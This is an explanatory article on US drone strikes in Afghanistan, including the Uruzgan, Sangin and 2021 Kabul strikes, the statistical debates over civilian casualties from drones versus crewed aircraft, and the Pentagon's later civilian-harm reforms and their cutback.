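McChrystal reprimanded four officers, including senior battalion and brigade leaders, and admonished two lower-ranking officers. These were administrative letters, not criminal penalties. A reprimand could go into an officer's permanent record after the officer had replied, while an admonishment stayed in a local file.

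None of the six letters went to the drone crew, which belonged to the Air Force. An Army inquiry could criticise the crew's conduct, but McHale could not recommend discipline. He could only ask for an Air Force investigation, and McChrystal passed on the request. In its first response (US Air Force, 2010), the Air Force quoted its chief of staff as saying that "mistakes were made". It also pointed out that the drone had not fired.

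Brigadier General Robert Otto finished the Air Force's investigation by the end of June. He accepted McHale's account of events but, according to Holder, thought McHale had overstated how much the crew contributed compared with the other causes. Each general's wish to protect his own service may partly explain the disagreement, but McHale had also recommended action against six Army officers.

### Who was leaning forward?

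The commander of the Predator crew's squadron had expected the criticism. One of McHale's investigators had told him by phone that the transcript had 19 passages in which the crew seemed predisposed to confirm a good target, and 13 in which they altered what the screeners had told them. The squadron commander replied that this was only talk inside the cockpit and had not affected the pilot's radio calls. He then sent two e-mails in four hours. He wrote that if his crew was leaning towards a strike, the ground controller "was already leaning extremely far forward" when they arrived.

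He was right about the order of events. The controller called the vehicles bad at 4:54 and was discussing the rules for an attack at 5:03, before the Predator crew had seen anything. His claim about the radio calls is much weaker. "Definite tactical movement" and "human shields" both went out over the radio, but the screeners' view that the convoy was leaving did not. The controller may have wanted a strike from the start, but the ground force commander waited more than three hours for better evidence, and much of the evidence he then received came from the crew.

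Gregory finds merit in both positions. In his reading, the gunship crew, the ground controller and the intercepted messages had already made the convoy appear to be a threat, and the Predator crew took up this view enthusiastically and did nothing to challenge it. But he argues more broadly that responsibility was spread across a network. The cockpit transcript came out first and is so vivid that many critics have relied almost entirely on it to tell the story. The full file adds the sleeping officers, the inexperienced duty captain, the loss of "Air" from "AirTIC", the colonel who misread the screen and the lawyer whose advice never reached Khod.

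Holder also warns against relying on the transcript, though for a different reason. Specialists use words in ways outsiders easily misread, and a record of one crew's talk isn't enough to explain a whole organisation. Holder notes that the decision to strike seems to have surprised the crew, who played a central part in watching the convoy but only a minor one in deciding what to do about it.

This correction is useful but can go too far. The ground force commander could not see the video, so the crew could influence his decision without making it. If the pilot had repeated the screener's message at 7:10, the commander might still have trusted the intercepts more. He would have been more likely to wait if Kandahar had told him about the Apaches or its lawyer's opinion. The case against the command posts therefore seems at least as strong as the case against the crew, even though the crew's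 words are more shocking.

### The Sangin strike of April 2011

Fourteen months later, a Predator killed two American servicemen in the Sangin valley of Helmand province. As in Uruzgan, an analyst's doubts had not reached the people who decided to strike. Within a week, the Los Angeles Times had linked the two cases in *2 U.S. troops killed by ‘friendly fire’ in Afghanistan* (2011). The newspaper's later reconstruction, *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan*, calls these the first known friendly-fire deaths from a drone attack.

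On the morning of April 6, 2011, Taliban fighters ambushed about two dozen Marines on a heavily mined road. A small group had moved west into the fields to guard the others. Their lieutenant, on his first combat tour, told his base that all his men were within 50 yards of the road, but part of the group had gone over 200 yards into the fields.

At 8:41 a.m., the drone's pilot in Nevada saw muzzle flashes beside three figures in a poppy field and took them for the enemy. An analyst in Indiana saw the same flashes and typed that three "friendlies" were in view, firing west, away from the Marines on the road. He almost immediately withdrew the word "friendlies" and wrote that he could not tell who they were, but he remained certain that they were firing west.

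The analyst's messages went to a mission intelligence coordinator in California and a trainee, who both thought the men were firing east. The trainee told him to double-check and did not pass his report to the drone crew. The analyst couldn't hear the radio traffic, so he did not know that a strike was imminent. At 8:49 officers at a base 12 miles away authorised the missile. It killed Staff Sergeant Jeremy Smith and Benjamin Rast, a Navy medic.

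In Uruzgan, the screeners' view that the convoy was leaving reached the drone crew but went no further. At Sangin, the analyst's doubts did not reach even the crew. The Uruzgan screeners had hours to repeat themselves, while the Sangin analyst, who was in Indiana, had about eight minutes, and Marines really were under fire. The unit directing the Sangin strike had recently changed its procedures to prevent "delay of missions by injection of comments" from analysts. Such delays were a real problem for soldiers in an ambush, but the analyst was the only person in the chain who had correctly seen which way the men were shooting.

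Colonel Randy Newman, the Marine who led the investigation, put much of the blame on the lieutenant, who had lost track of his men and could have called off the strike at any time before the drone fired. In his 381-page report, Newman attributed the deaths to "miscommunications" and found nobody culpably negligent. He also wrote that the analysts should have pressed their concerns harder. They answered that they had been trained not to intervene when American troops were in danger, unless they saw women and children or a possible war crime.

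When the pilot watched the recording, he saw that the flashes pointed away from the road. He could not explain how he had seen "exactly the opposite" at the time.

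## Did drones endanger civilians more than crewed aircraft?

The strikes in Uruzgan and Sangin show how people could misread a drone's video, but determining whether drones put civilians at more risk than crewed aircraft did requires counting many attacks. In the best-known count for Afghanistan, an analyst working for the American military found that a drone attack was about ten times as likely to kill or injure civilians as an attack by a crewed aircraft. Senior officials had been describing drones as unusually precise. Most of the evidence is still secret.

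### The case for precision

*The Precision of Drones* (Barela and Plaw, 2016) collects several official claims about how precise drones were. In 2011 John Brennan, President Barack Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said that American drones had not caused "a single collateral death" for about a year. Many people disputed this. Defense Secretary Leon Panetta called the armed drone "one of the most precise weapons" in the arsenal. According to Truthdig's *Drones Far Deadlier to Civilians Than Conventional Aircraft*, Obama said in May 2013 that conventional air power was "far less precise than drones". The officials were mostly defending strikes in Pakistan and Yemen, but if the precision came from the aircraft, it should have helped in Afghanistan too.

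A drone can watch a target for hours, so its crew can wait until civilians have left. Its missile is small, and Small Wars Journal's *RPA Ethics* points out that the crew can still divert it in flight. The crew is also in no danger, so it never has to fire to save itself.

In a reply quoted in Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder*, Mark Gubrud argued that drones use the same targeting equipment and guided weapons as the crewed aircraft they replace. The satellite link degrades the picture, and its delay can prevent a crew from aborting a strike at the last moment. Being safe in Nevada also helps less when a crew is trying to protect soldiers on the ground, as the Uruzgan crew was. Barela and Plaw are sympathetic to the case for precision, but concede that it has always relied more on intuition about what drones can do than on statistics.

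### What Larry Lewis counted

Larry Lewis worked at CNA, a nonprofit research organisation that does much of its work for the military. For the study *Drone Strikes: Civilian Casualty Considerations*, he analysed classified records of air attacks in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011 and of the civilian casualties they caused. Air attacks were then at their peak, and General McChrystal had already tightened the rules to protect civilians. In June 2013 the military released the study's executive summary but kept the rest classified.

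Two findings in the summary seem to contradict each other. Drones caused "close to the same number of civilian casualties per incident" as crewed aircraft, but were "an order of magnitude more likely" (about ten times) to cause them per engagement.

Derek Gregory, the geographer who reconstructed the Uruzgan strike, asked the Pentagon how an "engagement" differed from an "incident" and got no answer. Lewis then explained to him that an engagement is any use of force against a target, and that by "incident" he meant a civilian casualty incident, an engagement that kills or injures at least one civilian. The first finding is therefore about how many civilians were hurt in each incident, and the second is about how often engagements hurt civilians.

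The numbers in this example are invented:

| Invented figures | Crewed aircraft | Drones |
|---|---|---|
| Engagements | 1,000 | 100 |
| Civilian casualty incidents | 10 | 10 |
| Casualties in each incident | 3 | 3 |
| Total casualties | 30 | 30 |
| Engagements that hurt civilians | 1% | 10% |

Drones and crewed aircraft each hurt 30 people, in ten incidents of three people each. But a drone engagement is ten times as likely to hurt someone, because the ten drone incidents occur in 100 engagements, compared with 1,000 for crewed aircraft.

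Real drones carried out a smaller share of the attacks than the drones in the invented example. They released only 5 or 6 percent of the weapons in those years. If they also accounted for 5 percent of engagements, and each engagement was ten times as likely to hurt civilians as one by a crewed aircraft, drones would have caused about a third of the incidents and crewed aircraft the rest.

Many news reports got this wrong. The Guardian's report, which appears on Seenthis as *US drone strikes more deadly to Afghan civilians than manned aircraft*, called drone strikes ten times "more deadly", and other outlets wrote that drones killed ten times more civilians. The political scientist Charli Carpenter objected on the blog Duck of Minerva that Lewis had measured likelihood, not the number of deaths. She then made a smaller mistake, taking "per incident" to mean that the two kinds of aircraft had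 caused about the same total, until a reader corrected her. Lewis told Gregory that his result did not mean drones had hurt more civilians overall.

The published ratio also doesn't show how common civilian casualties were. A tenfold difference could mean 10 percent against 1 percent, or 1 percent against 0.1 percent. Lewis's later work on Pakistan gives a rough upper limit for Afghanistan. *Rethinking the Drone War* (Lewis and Vavrichek, 2016) calculates that about one in five drone strikes in Pakistan killed civilians between 2004 and 2013, and CNA's summary of the same research puts the average risk in Afghanistan lower. If so, fewer than 20 percent of drone engagements in Afghanistan hurt civilians, and fewer than about 2 percent of crewed ones did.

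### Why drones might have done worse

Lewis and Sarah Holewinski, who ran the advocacy group Center for Civilians in Conflict, wrote in a 2013 article that one reason was drone operators' and analysts' limited training in how to avoid harming civilians. More training would have taken time away from missions, and commanders wanted more missions. The group's press release, excerpted in Law in Action's *Civilian Deaths from Drone Strikes*, also cites the camera's narrow view and the difficulty of communicating when the crew and the analysts are in different places.

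Lewis also found that misidentification, which more accurate missiles do not prevent, caused most civilian casualty incidents in Afghanistan. American forces mistook men digging drainage ditches for men planting bombs, and farm tools for weapons. In other cases they correctly identified a fighter but assumed that everyone near him was a fighter too.

Misidentification doesn't explain the tenfold difference by itself, because soldiers and pilots of crewed aircraft made the same mistakes. It could explain the difference only if drone crews made them more often, or attacked more often in situations where such mistakes were likely. The summary recommends training to deal with "specific causal factors" behind the drones' record, but doesn't list those factors.

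Carpenter suggested in Duck of Minerva (2016) that CIA pilots might lack the Air Force's training in the law of war, but a reader replied that Air Force pilots also flew the CIA's drones. Lewis argued that civilian casualties depend less on the type of aircraft than on the whole process around it, including planning, training and learning from earlier mistakes. If he is right, better preparation could have reduced the difference between drones and crewed aircraft.

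### How far the tenfold figure can be trusted

Lewis warned Gregory that the figure applied to Afghanistan at a specific time and might not recur, although he expected the same risks to persist unless someone dealt with them. His caution was justified, because civilian deaths from drones in Pakistan fell almost to zero in 2013 while those in Afghanistan reportedly tripled, according to Just Security's *New study may explode some myths about drones*.

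Drones and crewed aircraft may also have flown different types of missions. If commanders used drones to hunt individuals in villages and jets to bomb fighters on a ridge, the drones would have a worse record even if their crews were just as careful. But attacks to help troops under fire leave less time to check for civilians, and if crewed aircraft made more of those, their record should have been worse. It is unclear from the summary whether Lewis adjusted for the type of mission.

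Drones also released few weapons, fewer than 300 a year, so a handful of incidents could change the result. In the invented example, moving three incidents from drones to crewed aircraft would cut the ratio from ten to about five.

It isn't always obvious whether to attribute an incident to a drone or a crewed aircraft. In Uruzgan, a few months before the study period, a drone watched a convoy but helicopters fired on it. Geographical Imaginations asked whether Lewis had distinguished drones that fired from drones that guided other aircraft, which is unclear from the study's public summary.

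The military's records were incomplete as well. After airstrikes in Deh Bala, in eastern Afghanistan, in July 2008, a spokesman denied that the Americans had hurt any civilians. The strikes had hit villagers walking to a wedding, and an American inquiry later confirmed dozens of casualties. Lewis noted that assessments from the air were much more likely than visits by soldiers to miss such mistakes. If soldiers visited the sites of drone strikes less often than those of crewed strikes, the real difference could have been more than tenfold.

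Nobody outside the government can check any of this. Carpenter asked the military to publish the study and its methods, even if it kept the raw data secret. But Lewis had better records than any outside researcher, and the officials who praised drones' precision had not published a comparable analysis. His finding is strong evidence that drones did not automatically protect civilians, but much weaker evidence that they are inherently more dangerous.

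### Zenko and Wolf's thirtyfold difference

In April 2016 Micah Zenko and Amelia Wolf, of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), gave a much larger figure in *Foreign Policy*, writing that drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia killed 35 times more civilians than crewed airstrikes in places such as Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan. In their own summary, *Are Drones More Precise Than Manned Aircraft?*, they put the figure at "roughly thirty times" and admitted that none of the data was wholly reliable.

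Carpenter called this a comparison of apples and oranges, because the drone strikes and the crewed strikes took place in different countries. Islamic State held towns and front lines in Iraq and Syria. In Pakistan, the targets lived among civilians, which would have made attacks by any aircraft more dangerous to civilians. Afghanistan is also a poor example of a crewed air campaign, since drones released more than half the weapons there in 2015.

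Barela and Plaw found three further problems:

- Zenko and Wolf counted individual bombs and missiles in Iraq and Syria, but whole strikes for the drones. The monitoring group Airwars listed 44,402 bombs and missiles in 12,896 strikes, or more than three per strike.
- For Iraq and Syria they averaged Airwars' count of 1,118 civilian deaths with the Pentagon's count of 35, which cut the total almost in half. They had no official count to average in for the drones.
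- They compared two recent years in Iraq and Syria with about seven years of drone strikes. The drone strikes killed an average of 1.7 civilians each in 2009 but only 0.05 in 2015.

By Barela and Plaw's figures, correcting the first two problems would leave a drone strike about seven times as deadly to civilians as a strike in Iraq or Syria. Also comparing the same years reverses the result, so the choice of years is the most important of the three problems.

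Several versions of the comparison appeared in 2016:

| Comparison | Civilian deaths from drones relative to crewed aircraft |
|---|---|
| Zenko and Wolf, April | 35 times |
| Official figures, as of July | 59 times |
| Official figures, as of November | 21 times |
| Barela and Plaw, for 2014–2016 | 0.7 times |

Barela and Plaw give the July figure. The November figure comes from Zenko's later calculation of 0.19 civilian deaths per drone strike and 0.009 per airstrike in Iraq and Syria, given in Seenthis' *U.S. Airstrikes in Iraq and Syria, Versus #Drone Strikes in Pakistan*. The official drone figures had not changed since July, so the ratio must have fallen because the rate for airstrikes in Iraq and Syria rose. Barela and Plaw had warned that the Pentagon would probably acknowledge more deaths there.

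Their own result is also fragile because it depends on about nine civilian deaths in 130 drone strikes. Four or five more deaths would have erased the drones' advantage. It also still compares different countries, so neither calculation can confirm or refute what Lewis found within Afghanistan.

### The UN mission's counts

The United Nations Assistance Mission in Afghanistan (UNAMA) investigated civilian casualties on the ground where it could, interviewing witnesses, officials and soldiers. Its *Afghanistan Annual Report 2013* (2014) sorted the victims of international air attacks by type of aircraft. The "unknown" row below is the total minus the other rows.

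| Aircraft, 2013 | Killed | Injured |
|---|---|---|
| Drones | 45 | 14 |
| Helicopters | 18 | 14 |
| Crewed planes | 29 | 8 |
| Unknown | 26 | 28 |
| Total | 118 | 64 |

The drone casualties came from 19 incidents, an average of 3.1 per incident. The other 35 incidents averaged 3.5. This is consistent with Lewis's finding that drone and crewed aircraft incidents were about equally severe, although some of the 35 involved aircraft of unknown type, which may have included drones.

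UNAMA's figures can't be used to test his other finding because they don't include the number of engagements that hurt nobody. Civilian casualties from drone attacks more than tripled from 2012 to 2013, but that could reflect more attacks, a higher risk in each attack, or both. Drones still caused a very small share of civilian casualties in 2013, when all international air attacks together accounted for only 2 percent.

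The count of victims could depend heavily on who investigated. On September 7, 2013, a drone hit a vehicle in Kunar province. The NATO force at first denied that the strike could have hurt civilians. After more than 50 interviews, UNAMA concluded that it had killed ten people and badly injured a four-year-old girl. In the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Civilian drone deaths triple in Afghanistan, UN agency finds* (2014), a NATO spokesman said the force accepted responsibility for at least three casualties. He said it had watched the vehicle persistently without knowing there were civilians inside.

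UNAMA and NATO sometimes agreed on who had died but not on whether he was a civilian. In *Drone Strikes and Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan*, Zenko quotes UNAMA's account of a June 2013 missile attack that killed a man clearing mines with 80 others near Kandahar. UNAMA considered him a civilian, while NATO said he planted bombs. The two missiles were precise, since nobody else was physically hurt. The account doesn't identify the aircraft.

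According to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *US airstrikes in Afghanistan killing civilians at greatest rate for seven years* (2016), American air attacks killed an average of one civilian for every four strikes in 2015, up from one for every 11 in 2014. Drones' share of the attacks also grew, but a crewed AC-130 gunship accounted for much of the increase in the death rate. It killed 42 of the year's 103 victims when it attacked a hospital in Kunduz. Without that attack, the rate would still have risen, to about one death for every seven strikes.

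Barela and Plaw also used the Bureau's list of individual 2015 strikes. Drones carried out 91 of the 135 listed strikes but caused less than a third of the civilian casualties. This appears to contradict Lewis, but the hospital attack probably accounts for most of the crewed aircraft's share. The list also covers only about a third of the 411 strikes that the Air Force recorded that year.

### Operation Haymaker

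In October 2015 The Intercept published leaked military documents on Operation Haymaker, an American special operations campaign in northeastern Afghanistan. According to The Intercept's summary, reprinted in Muckraker Farm's *The Drone Papers* (2015), airstrikes killed more than 200 people between January 2012 and February 2013, only 35 of whom were the intended targets. Over one five-month period, nearly 90 percent of the dead were not the intended targets. The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush* describes an American intelligence network that was strong, at least on paper, and included informants on the ground.

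These numbers don't show how many civilians died. A person killed who wasn't the intended target could have been a passing farmer or a fighter travelling with the target, and Fortune (2015) notes that The Intercept's source said these people were not necessarily all civilians. The figures don't compare drones with crewed aircraft either. The summary refers to "airstrikes", although Mother Jones (2015) described them as drone strikes.

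The civilian toll is uncertain. UNAMA recorded 125 civilians killed by international aircraft of all kinds across Afghanistan in 2012. Over 14 months in just one region, the Haymaker strikes killed more than 165 people who were not the intended targets. Either many of them were fighters or UNAMA missed many civilians. Both are plausible, because UNAMA left out anyone whose status it could not establish.

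## The Kabul drone strike of August 2021

The last American drone strike of the war killed an aid worker and nine members of his extended family in Kabul on August 29, 2021, a day before the final troops left. Drones had followed his car for eight hours. The military said it had stopped an Islamic State car bomb, and took almost three weeks to admit that this was wrong.

### Sixty warnings and a white Corolla

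On August 26 a suicide bomber from ISIS-K, Islamic State's Afghan branch, attacked a crowded gate at Kabul airport and killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans. The remaining American troops were running an evacuation from inside the airport, and the Taliban held the city around them.

General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of Central Command, gave the fullest official timeline of what followed in a briefing transcribed by U.S. Central Command (2021). In the 36 hours before the strike, commanders at the airport and in the strike cell, the team directing drone attacks, received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent attacks. Some supported each other and some conflicted. A white Toyota Corolla came up repeatedly. The best lead was a Kabul compound that analysts connected with ISIS-K, and on the morning of August 29 up to six Reaper drones were watching it.

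At 8:52 a.m. a white Corolla arrived there. Two men got out, took a bag from a third man and drove off, and the drones followed them. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an electrical engineer who had worked for 15 years for Nutrition & Education International (NEI), a charity based in California. He was driving colleagues around and doing work for the charity.

Ahmadi picked up another passenger and at 9:35 reached a compound where, later that morning, the men unloaded bags and jugs. At about the same time, an intelligence report came in that an ISIS-K cell leader was dropping off supplies somewhere in Kabul. After a stop at another office, the Corolla returned to the compound at 2:00 p.m., and several men loaded its trunk. Ahmadi left at 3:47, dropped off his passengers one by one, and at 4:51 backed into the courtyard of his home. The house was about three kilometres from the airport, closer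 than the car had been all day.

Everything the cameras showed had an ordinary explanation. The explanations below come from McKenzie and from the Washington Examiner's *US gives no answer on relocations, compensation for drone strike victims' family*. The phrase "erratic route" comes from an internal military review that The New York Times obtained, as reported in The Intercept's *The U.S. Still Owes Money to Family of 10 Afghans It Killed* (2023).

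| What the drones showed | How the military read it | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| Stops all over the city | An "erratic route" | Lifts for colleagues and office errands |
| A computer bag | A possible bomb, since the airport attacker had used such a bag | His boss's laptop |
| Jugs and other items going into the trunk | Explosives | Water for his neighbourhood, which was short of it |
| A man walking up to the parked car | A co-conspirator | Probably a relative |
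| A large fireball after the missile hit | Explosives in the car | Most likely a propane tank behind it |

The commander of the strike cell, who was elsewhere in the region, had the authority to fire. His team thought the car could reach the airport within moments. They also believed that hitting it while it was standing still would reduce the danger to civilians, and they set a single Hellfire missile to explode inside it. The missile hit at 4:53, as children from the family were running out to greet Ahmadi.

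According to the ACLU (American Civil Liberties Union), which represents the survivors and the charity, the dead were Ahmadi; his sons Zamir, 20, Faisal, 16, and Farzad, 10; his cousin Naser, 30; and five younger children of the extended family, the youngest of whom was two. Three of those five were the children of his brother Romal.

McKenzie told reporters that this "was not a rushed strike" but also that the team had been short of time. The strike cell watched the car for eight hours and learned mostly where it went, but it had only two minutes to study the courtyard. McKenzie said that "we now know" the compound where Ahmadi loaded his car included an NEI office, so the people following him apparently did not know that he kept returning to an American charity. They could not send anyone to check, because there were no American troops or local partners outside the airport.

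### From "righteous strike" to "tragic mistake"

The next day Major General Hank Taylor of the Joint Staff told reporters that the strike had hit "an imminent ISIS-K threat". He cited significant secondary explosions as evidence that the car had carried explosives. On September 1, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called it "a righteous strike", though he accepted that others might have died.

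By then the military had reasons for doubt. Central Command had acknowledged possible civilian casualties about six hours after the strike. The strike cell reviewed its footage and found a few partly hidden figures moving in the compound, and McKenzie ordered an investigation within 24 hours. The military, rather than reporters, started the inquiry, but the Pentagon did not change its public position while it was under way.

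The New York Times published a video reconstruction on September 10. It included footage from the charity's security cameras, which showed Ahmadi and a colleague filling containers with water that afternoon. The drones had recorded the same containers from the air, but not what was going into them. Weapons experts who looked at the courtyard for the newspaper saw none of the damage they would have expected from a second, larger explosion.

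McKenzie admitted the error a week later, calling the strike "a tragic mistake". When asked how much he had relied on the Times, he said his investigators had used some of its work along with their own extensive resources. Central Command might have reached the same conclusion without the Times, but it would probably have taken longer and might have found the error easier to keep quiet about.

McKenzie also said that the strike cell had followed the wrong Corolla from the start because of where that car had stopped, and had not lost one Corolla and picked up another. He still believed the first compound was an ISIS-K site, and said that militants fired rockets at the airport from there less than 24 hours later. According to CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike*, the military never tracked the Corolla that the intelligence had described, if there was one.

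### What Said's review found

Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin then ordered a second review by Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the Air Force. Said's team started again from the original evidence and interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of them directly involved in the strike. Their report is classified, but the Department of Defense released a summary of about a page, titled *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), and Said discussed the review with reporters in November.

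He concluded that those involved had believed they were attacking an imminent threat, and that they were wrong about both the car and who was near it. He attributed the deaths to "execution errors" combined with confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication. Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. A man putting jugs into a car outside an office, an act ordinary in itself, looked suspicious to people who had already spent hours following that car as a likely bomb.

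Said also found that at least one child was visible on the video two minutes before launch, about when the car pulled in. He insisted that nobody in the strike cell had noticed. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* quotes him as saying that even afterwards the child was not "100 percent obvious". But The Intercept wrote that intelligence analysts had observed children at the scene moments before the strike. Both accounts could be true if the analysts were somewhere else and could not reach the strike cell in time, much as the screeners' doubts did not reach the ground commander in Uruzgan. The public summary does not describe the communication breakdowns, so it does not show whether this happened.

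Said found no violation of the law of war and no criminal negligence. This is consistent with his other findings, because a strike based on a reasonable mistake can be lawful, and he thought the belief behind this one "was not unreasonable; it just turned out to be incorrect". Outsiders can't judge whether it was reasonable to conclude that the car held a bomb, because that depends on the 60 intelligence reports and how many of them conflicted, and they can't read those reports. Said did not answer to Central Command, but he was still a Pentagon officer reviewing a Pentagon operation.

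His recommendations applied to strikes made under time pressure in cities. He wanted the military to review how it checks for civilians before firing, and to share more information about the overall situation among the people taking part. To counter confirmation bias, he proposed a "red team" to argue against the prevailing interpretation of the intelligence.

A red team, assigned to doubt the target, might well have helped in Kabul. It could have asked whose office that was at any time after 9:35 a.m. It would have been much less useful after 4:51 p.m., when the car was in a courtyard nobody had been watching. The Uruzgan case suggests that a red team would also need a direct line to whoever gives the order.

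### The decision to discipline no one

General Said left punishment to the chain of command, which could retrain people, make them requalify or dismiss them. In December 2021 Austin accepted his senior commanders' recommendation to do none of these. Pentagon spokesman John Kirby said the strike was a breakdown in process and "not the result of negligence, not the result of misconduct", in remarks repeated by The Washington Times (2022). McKenzie, who had called himself "fully responsible", was not disciplined either. By comparison, six Army officers received reprimands or admonishments after the Uruzgan strike.

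One argument for the decision to punish no one is that if many people each made a small, understandable error, punishing one of them would be arbitrary and might discourage others from telling the truth to future investigators. But by that argument, the more people take part in a strike, the less likely anyone is to be held accountable for it.

Steven Kwon, NEI's president, asked how the military could follow an aid worker for eight hours without working out who he was. That is a better question than whether anyone broke the law, but Said did not answer it in his published findings. The ACLU's Hina Shamsi objected that such errors were all too common in American strikes and that the recommendations would not prevent more of them. Adam Schiff, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee and had access to secret briefings, said, without giving details, that he had "serious concerns" that the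 public findings did not address.

The footage became public only after The New York Times sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act. In a joint statement with the ACLU, Kwon called the footage "painful confirmation" of the devastation.

### The strike on Ayman al-Zawahiri

Reporters asked McKenzie what the mistake meant for "over-the-horizon" strikes, attacks launched from outside Afghanistan, which would be the only kind the United States could carry out there after the withdrawal. He rejected the comparison, saying the Kabul strike was an act of self-defence against a threat that seemed minutes away. In future, he said, crews would watch a target with several aircraft to build up a record of the person's routine, or "pattern of life", and would probably have to meet a higher standard than reasonable certainty.

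Eleven months later a strike in Kabul went much as he had described. On July 31, 2022, a CIA drone fired two Hellfire missiles at Ayman al-Zawahiri, bin Laden's successor as leader of al Qaeda, as he stood on the balcony of a house in the city centre. According to American officials, analysts identified his family at the house, then spent months confirming that he was there too. They noticed that he often came out onto the balcony, and studied how the house was built to work out how to kill him without bringing it down on his relatives. President Joe Biden approved the attack about a week before. The officials said nobody else died.

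This account, like the first account of the Ahmadi strike, comes from the government that carried out the strike. Officials acknowledged that they had no DNA evidence of al-Zawahiri's death, but no evidence of civilian deaths seems to have emerged since.

The CIA had far more time, and its analysts began with a particular man. They could keep checking whether he was the person on the balcony, and wait another day if they were unsure. The strike cell in August 2021 began instead with a make and colour of car, and never established who was driving. It also believed that waiting might lead to deaths at the airport. Long surveillance is therefore a good safeguard when the attacker can choose when to strike, but a commander who thinks a bomb is on its way doesn't have time for it.

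### The action plan and the instruction

In January 2022 Austin ordered a plan to reduce civilian harm in all American operations. Just Security attributes the plan to damaging press coverage of strikes in Afghanistan and Syria and to pressure from civil society groups, though it also drew on nine official and commissioned studies going back to 2013. It came out on August 25, 2022, as the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, with 11 objectives and 133 actions due by the end of September 2025.

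Some of the plan's measures look like a response to the Kabul strike. The plan called for red teams to prevent mistaken identification, and for standard terms to express how certain an identification is. Each major command would gain staff who study the civilian surroundings of its targets. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence would train people and collect lessons, and a central database would hold records of civilian harm, which had been scattered across commands.

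DoDI 3000.17, the instruction that followed on December 21, 2023, turned much of this into standing policy. Commands must assess reports of civilian harm from any source and accept a report if the harm "more likely than not" occurred. *From Promise to Peril* (Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett, 2026) explains that commanders can offer victims an acknowledgement, money, medical care, repairs or a memorial, after consulting the people affected where practicable. The earlier policy had limited condolence payments to "friendly" civilians and justified them as a tool of counterinsurgency. The new policy made expressing condolences and helping with the harm purposes in themselves, though it did not entitle anyone to a payment.

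The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that the military had mostly completed seven of the 11 objectives by February 2025 and partly completed the other four. The Army had reopened a school for red teams in August 2023, and the Joint Special Operations Command had required training on cognitive bias before deployment. But progress was slow even before the political change of 2025. Fourteen parts of the department had trouble finding qualified staff, and the committee in charge did not settle which office was responsible for each action until December 2024, with less than a year to go.

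### What remains of the reforms

Pete Hegseth, who became defense secretary in January 2025, regarded the civilian-protection programme as an obstacle to "maximum lethality". Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), a ProPublica investigation, reports that he asked the top commanders to choose between cutting 65 percent of the staff, keeping only a small office in Washington, and abolishing the programme. Nine chose the staff cut and two refused all three options. Only the Army's civilian leadership wanted to abolish the programme. Central Command warned that cuts would raise the risk of "target misidentification", the error that had killed the Ahmadis.

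In March 2025 staff learned that their offices would close, Ismay and Khan reported at the time in *Hegseth cuts Pentagon work on preventing civilian harm*. The closures were not quite complete. Figures for the centre come from The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), which drew on an unreleased Pentagon report.

| Staff working on civilian harm | Early 2025 | Early 2026 |
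|---|---|---|
| Whole department | just under 200 | about two dozen, some part-time |
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | 40 | 9 |
| Central Command | 16 (Defense One) or 10 (The Intercept) | 1 |

The Army stopped funding the database, which had been due to start operating on October 1, 2025. It also stopped funding instructors for the red teams, which Said had proposed as a remedy for confirmation bias. Madison Hunke of the Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC) told The Intercept that the Pentagon had cut back the new centre shortly after it became fully operational, leaving it "minimal time to show value".

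The remaining staff developed a prototype AI assistant that analyses data about civilians near an operation. In an Army exercise it reportedly cut assessment time by 97 percent, but that figure doesn't measure accuracy. Thompson and colleagues write that the Pentagon is replacing human analysts with AI assessments, but The Intercept describes only a prototype that several units have asked to use. With faster analysis, the strike cell might have learned something about the courtyard in its two minutes, but the mistake about the car developed over eight hours in which the team had plenty of data and misread it.

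The rules formally remain in place. In May 2026 the inspector general noted that Hegseth had never announced a decision on proposals to scrap the plan and the instruction, and that federal law still requires a civilian casualty policy and the centre. The department had asked Congress to repeal the requirement for the centre. When the inspector general recommended a plan for complying with the law, the Pentagon's policy chief did not agree that one was needed.

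The *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026), published in August by the Department of War, the Pentagon's new secondary name, still cites the 2023 instruction as the basis for its assessments. It acknowledges that three American air strikes in Yemen in 2025 killed 153 civilians. Investigators did not visit the sites or interview witnesses, because the areas were contested. The report calls condolence money "not appropriate" in each case but gives no reason. The assessment process still works to some extent, but in these cases it led to nothing for the victims.

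In February 2026 an American strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 100 children. Early accounts of the military's unpublished investigation blame outdated intelligence. Several senators have asked whether the staff cuts contributed. They may have, since the staff's job included checking what was next to a target, but a strike can also go wrong with a full staff.

In April 2026 the department's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, proposed rebuilding the programme with 70 full-time staff, about 35 percent of the old number, and moving the centre from the Army to the Joint Staff. Commanders supported the plan, according to Defense One, which described it in August as a proposal. In September the United States sent no delegation when a multinational group on protecting civilians, which it had helped found, met at NATO headquarters (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers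 meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

### The promised payments and resettlement

On October 14, 2021, Colin Kahl, then the Pentagon's policy chief, met Kwon by video to discuss condolence payments for the Ahmadis and help moving to the United States. The next day, Ahmadi's brother Emal said he had still not heard from the American government, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. pledges to pay relatives of Afghan civilians killed in drone strike* (2021). The pledge did not specify an amount. Earlier payments to Afghan families had ranged from $131 to $35,000.

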